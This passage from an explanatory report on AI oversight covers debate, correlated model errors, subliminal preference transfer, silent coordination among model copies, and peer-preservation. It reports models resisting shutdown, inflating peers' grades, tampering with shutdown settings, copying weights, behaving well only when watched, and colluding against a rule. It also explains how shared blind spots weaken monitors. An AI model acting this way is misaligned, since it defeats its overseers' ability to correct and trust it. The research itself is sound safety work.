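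Fining Bob for accusations that the judge rejects might help. If the judge believes 10% of false accusations, making one is worth 0.1 − 0.9f on average, where f is the fine, so a fine above about 0.11 makes false accusations lose points. If the judge believes 60% of true accusations, those are still worth making with any fine below 1.5. But because the fine takes points from Bob without giving them to Alice, the two scores no longer add up to a constant. Their combined score would then sometimes be higher if Bob kept quiet, which gives them a reason to collude again.

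Checking evidence automatically is safer where it is possible. The software in the story experiment would have caught Bob's invented quotations. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) found that dishonest debaters used fake evidence and an overconfident tone, and it too proposes checking quotations word for word. It also replaces the contest with a format in which both AIs try to help the judge.

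Cooperation can work well with honest models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a format in which the AIs resolved their disagreements step by step did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both AIs for honesty but decided against it because nobody can define honesty precisely enough to score it, so the AIs could collude by telling the same consistent lie. A cooperative format therefore lacks the protection against joint lies that was the reason for using debate.

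### The judge, the computing bill and training in persuasion

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Some judges instead checked less once a critic was involved.

People may be better suited to judging, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests, but they are expensive. The human judging in the story experiment took more than a thousand hours, and training a model requires far more verdicts than that experiment did.

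A weakness in the judge can also ruin the training. In early runs of the 2026 experiment, Bob won on almost every problem by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting him to 150 words solved this, but it left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Training through debate also needs more computation. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch improved Alice's solutions. Using separate models for Alice and Bob would have doubled the memory. For checking answers without training, a single critique takes less computation than a debate, and it gave most of debate's benefit in experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in those experiments, but they helped in the 2026 training experiment when the judge was especially weak.

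The most worrying drawback is that debate trains AIs to be convincing. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, fear that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. The advantage of arguing for the truth may not offer much protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that this advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, and suggests that it may shrink further as AIs become more persuasive.

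An opponent can restrain a persuasive AI during training, but Irving and colleagues expected developers to save time by using the trained AI without one. The AI would then argue unopposed, like the consultants in the story experiment, whose judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. A developer that trains its AIs by debate therefore has good reason to keep using a critic afterwards, at least for important answers.

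## Whether different AI models have different aims

A developer that keeps a critic in use has to choose a model for the job. Using a model from another company does not guarantee independent decisions, even though the maker and weights are different. Such a model looks like the safest choice because extra copies of one model did nothing to break up the plot in the earlier 20-system example.

### Mistakes, rewards and aims

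Models can differ in their mistakes, their rewards or their aims, and people discussing AI diversity often confuse these differences. Two models make different mistakes if they get different questions wrong. They have different rewards if their developers scored them on different things in training. They have different aims if they would try to bring about different outcomes when given the choice.

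AI models that differ in one way may still be alike in another. Two accountants who trained at the same firm may overlook the same errors, even if one is honest and the other is an embezzler. Similarly, models with opposed rewards may share an aim, as two debaters might if they are copies of one model.

Shared mistakes mainly weaken monitoring, because a second monitor misses what the first one missed. Shared aims make it less likely that one of the colluding models will defect. Of mistakes, aims and rewards, developers directly set only the rewards. Mistakes are by far the easiest to measure, because measuring them takes only an answer key, and most of the large studies of whether models differ are about mistakes.

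### Models that get the same questions wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Good models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

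| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, so most of the overlap remains when a developer picks another developer's model. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs.

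Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap is justified, because all the firms were filling the same job and good judges should agree about who is unsuitable.

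Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Their measure of similarity has the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of the score, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

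Nine models then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice questions with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

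In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues caution that they found correlations without establishing causes, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

The effect on monitoring could be large. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of collusive messages. If their failures are independent, only 1% of the messages get past both. If the second monitor misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% do. But a monitor with the same blind spots as the agents it watches may still aim to report whatever it does detect. Neither study tested this, because both measured mistakes rather than aims.

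### Developers and cooperative behaviour

Developers rarely publish details of the rewards they use in training, but differences in training seem to affect how models behave towards each other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games that reward coordination or competition. They differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

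How much a model cooperated was better predicted by who developed it than by its size or reasoning ability. Developers train on much of the same public text, so Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation to the choices each developer makes in later training.

Some of these differences could matter if AIs tried to collude. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. AIs whose plan depended on one decisive final step would have good reason not to trust a partner that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro.

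But if a developer paired two models because they behave differently, the next update could remove that difference. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The experiment also shows only how models play for points that a prompt assigns them, which is weak evidence of what they would pursue without a score.

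### Preferences passed on through numbers

Models can also acquire preferences from other models. Cloud and colleagues discovered a case of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers cats.

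In the original experiments, this worked mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. The instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to push its own activity in the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher largely prevented the effect, even with the instruction in place. The same direction may have no meaning in a model with different weights.

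*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent. The Llama student had never named cats before training, so a weak effect does cross between model families.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what teacher and student models need to have in common, using small open models called Pythia that differ in known ways. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on the text in a different order, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

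Having a different base model from the teacher protected the student much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a method that developers often use to make small models from large ones. With this method, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different model had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. Two models sold by different companies could therefore share preferences because one learned from the other or both learned from a third.

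Nief and colleagues found that the number effect usually weakened or vanished if the student got a different opening instruction in the test than in training. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, warns that a trait may still be present when it doesn't show.

These experiments measure preferences, which resemble aims more than mistakes do. But a model risks nothing by naming a favourite animal, so the experiments don't show that an aim it would take risks for passes to another model as easily.

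### Why copies choose alike

A language model turns a prompt into a probability for each possible answer and then draws one. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probabilities. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the copies agree with probability

p₁² + p₂² + …

A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will agree with its copy 82% of the time, even if neither has any information about the other. To match the other deliberately, a copy only has to pick the answer that seems most obvious to it. People do the same when they meet at the main railway station without having arranged a place. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point.

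*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 301 people with 16 models on questions such as "name any city". Some participants could give any valid answer, some would gain by matching the answer of a partner they couldn't talk to, and some by giving a different answer from their partner's.

| How often two answers agreed | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
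|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model were better than people at finding each other and worse at avoiding each other. Pairs of different models fell between copies and people, so using several models weakens silent coordination but doesn't reduce it to the human level. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy barely changed the results.

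Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested whether copies would use this ability to break a rule. They built a small version of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model took a four-question quiz, and each copy's notes held only two of the answers. The copies could write to the wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's answer only by guessing the exact page title. The instructions banned sharing answers and didn't mention that other copies were taking the quiz.

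On average across five models, copies obtained 17% of their missing answers this way with 2 players, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Larger groups did better because a copy needed only one of the many others to have posted the answer under the title it guessed. In the biggest groups, some copies also responded to what they read. Google's Gemma 3 27B posted more often after seeing a page that many others had written on.

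Mixing models helped, because different models tended to pick different titles. Two Gemma copies picked the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies did so 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy matched only about 5% of the time. The share of answers obtained by an evenly mixed group of four was 15 percentage points lower than the average for the two models' unmixed groups. In a group of 16, the gap was only 6 points.

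The gap may keep shrinking as groups grow. Only 3.5% of Qwen's titles matched Gemma's most common title, but if 64 copies of Qwen each post an answer independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one will use it. Differences in habit are therefore a better safeguard in small groups than in groups as large as the one in July.

Tan and colleagues measured coordination and willingness to break a rule in a game where a copy lost nothing by sharing. Willingness varied a lot between models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded 55% of the time without the rule and never with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded in either case. Gemma colluded 73% of the time in groups of 16 despite the rule.

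### Cooperating with a likely twin

An agent gives up nothing by matching a copy's page title, but it may give up a reward by not reporting the copy. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the other player will make the same choice as the agent with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

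Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound according to evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what its twin will do. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect instead, since its choice doesn't affect the twin and defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the twin does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested which view models act on. Nine models played a single round after receiving a score for how similar the other player was to them. Without a score, all but the oldest model almost always defected. Six of the nine cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never above that.

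The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain, with hardly any about the common good. This supports the earlier worry that selfish agents won't race to confess if they believe they think alike.

Using models from different developers may not prevent them from believing that they are similar. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they tended to rate it very high. But cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, and a developer can also withhold from each model the others' reasoning and any information about who they are.

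### Models that protect other models

Some of the most direct evidence about aims comes from tests in which a model could save another AI from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The experimenters gave each model a task and told it about its past dealings with another AI, its peer, but did not ask it to protect the peer.

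*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. In another scenario, a model had to grade its peers' work, and poor scores would lead to a shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the scores, tampered with shutdown settings or copied a peer's weights to another server. Some graded accurately only when they thought people were watching.

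All eight models protected peers at least some of the time, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. They protected peers that had been cooperative more, but also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

This weakens the case for relying on different developers to produce different aims, because six developers' training left room for the same unassigned goal. However, the behaviour may have a fairly innocent source. Human writing contains many examples of loyalty to colleagues and reluctance to destroy things, and a model that had learned from them might protect a peer in a made-up company even if it had no goal of helping AIs gain power.

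A developer choosing a critic needs to know whether a model protects any AI it has worked with or mainly those that share its origin. A test could compare how the model treats two peers with the same record of helping, one a copy of itself and the other from another developer. The July incident doesn't show which matters more, because both models on the message board came from OpenAI. If past cooperation matters more than common origin, the simplest precaution is to use critics that have no history with the systems they check.

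### How deep a difference goes

Developers can make their systems differ in several ways, which the table lists roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

| What the developer changes | What the systems still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or role | All their weights | Almost nothing |
| Reward | The base model and most of what it learned | Another round of training |
| Training data and starting weights | The developer's methods | Training a new model |
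| Developer | Much public text, and perhaps data from the same models | Fees, and confidential material in another company's hands |

Changing a model's instructions can have large effects, as the rule against sharing did for Claude Opus 4.6, but the effects are unreliable. Ballestero and colleagues gave copies of a model different human personas, with details such as age and occupation. When the goal was to give different answers, the copies still agreed more often than people did. Making their answers more random reduced agreement further, but it also made them worse at matching when that was the goal.

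Training a model on a different reward has a deeper effect because it changes the model's weights. The agents in the previous section that learned to reject work without evidence kept rejecting it even when an untrained partner accepted it. But two systems built on the same base model may both keep an aim that the base model had before they were trained on different rewards.

Training a new model from scratch removes much more of what two systems share. In the Pythia experiments, changing only the order of the training text cut the typical transfer from 35 points to 6. Few developers could afford to train many frontier models for this purpose, so they would probably have to buy different models from other companies.

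Another developer's model has different weights and rewards, and probably some different training data. But the buyer can't choose these differences, and may not know whether the model was trained on outputs from the buyer's own model. Goel and colleagues' measure could help a buyer choose a monitor with different blind spots. To find one with different aims, the buyer would have to offer the two models a chance to gain together by harming people, and count how often one exposes the other.

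### When AIs can't reach an agreement

If a developer does produce AIs with different aims, they may fight or sabotage each other. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this could be catastrophic even if every system did what its own developer wanted. In the Cuban missile crisis, neither the US nor the Soviet government wanted a nuclear war, but they nearly had one. Torges doubts that making both leaders superintelligent would have guaranteed a peaceful outcome.

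One reason is that there may be several acceptable deals and no agreed way to choose between them. Suppose two AIs are choosing between two plans, and each prefers a different one. Each gets 3 if both adopt its favourite, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they choose differently. If they can't communicate and neither has a reason to give way, the balanced strategy is for each to insist on its favourite with probability 3/5. They then agree only 48% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both adopted the other's favourite. But an AI known to accept any deal would be easy to exploit.

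Different beliefs can also rule out a deal. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 10, and a fight would destroy 4 and leave 6 for the winner. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 3 from a fight, so both prefer an equal split. If each is 90% sure that it would win, each expects 5.4 and would reject anything less, so no split of the 10 would satisfy both.

Torges thinks such failures are more likely between systems that developers trained separately, because training teaches a system to deal with partners like those it has encountered. Human bargaining also varies between groups. In a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer, average offers from Western students were usually 42–48%. In fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%, so people in one society may reject an offer that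 seems fair in another.

Leaving the problem to later, cleverer AIs may not work, because they would first have to agree on a method for settling disputes, and each method favours someone. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed, partly because they don't yet know which method would favour them. Developers could train separate systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together.

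Torges leans towards the joint system. It would remove bargaining between AIs, reduce the pressure to race, and be harder for a developer to back out of. But the developers would have to agree on what it should do and run it together. Separate systems that can deal with each other need less administration, and once developers have agreed on a standard, none gains by abandoning it. Torges expects many developers, especially rival governments, to prefer separate systems.

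Both solutions weaken the safeguard Drexler wanted from having many different systems. If a joint system went wrong, there might be no comparable rival to expose it. Compatible systems would remain separate, but the skills that let them settle a dispute peacefully would also help them strike a deal against people. The tournaments Torges suggests between different companies' AIs have the same drawback, because they would give the AIs practice in reaching agreements with each other.

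Opposed aims are much safer in AI systems that check work than in systems that carry it out, so a developer could limit the damage by choosing where to use them. Two critics with opposed aims that can only comment on a plan may waste time and mislead people, but they can't do each other much harm. Agents that can change code or shut down machines can. Anthropic's agents with conflicting instructions, for example, tried to shut each other down.
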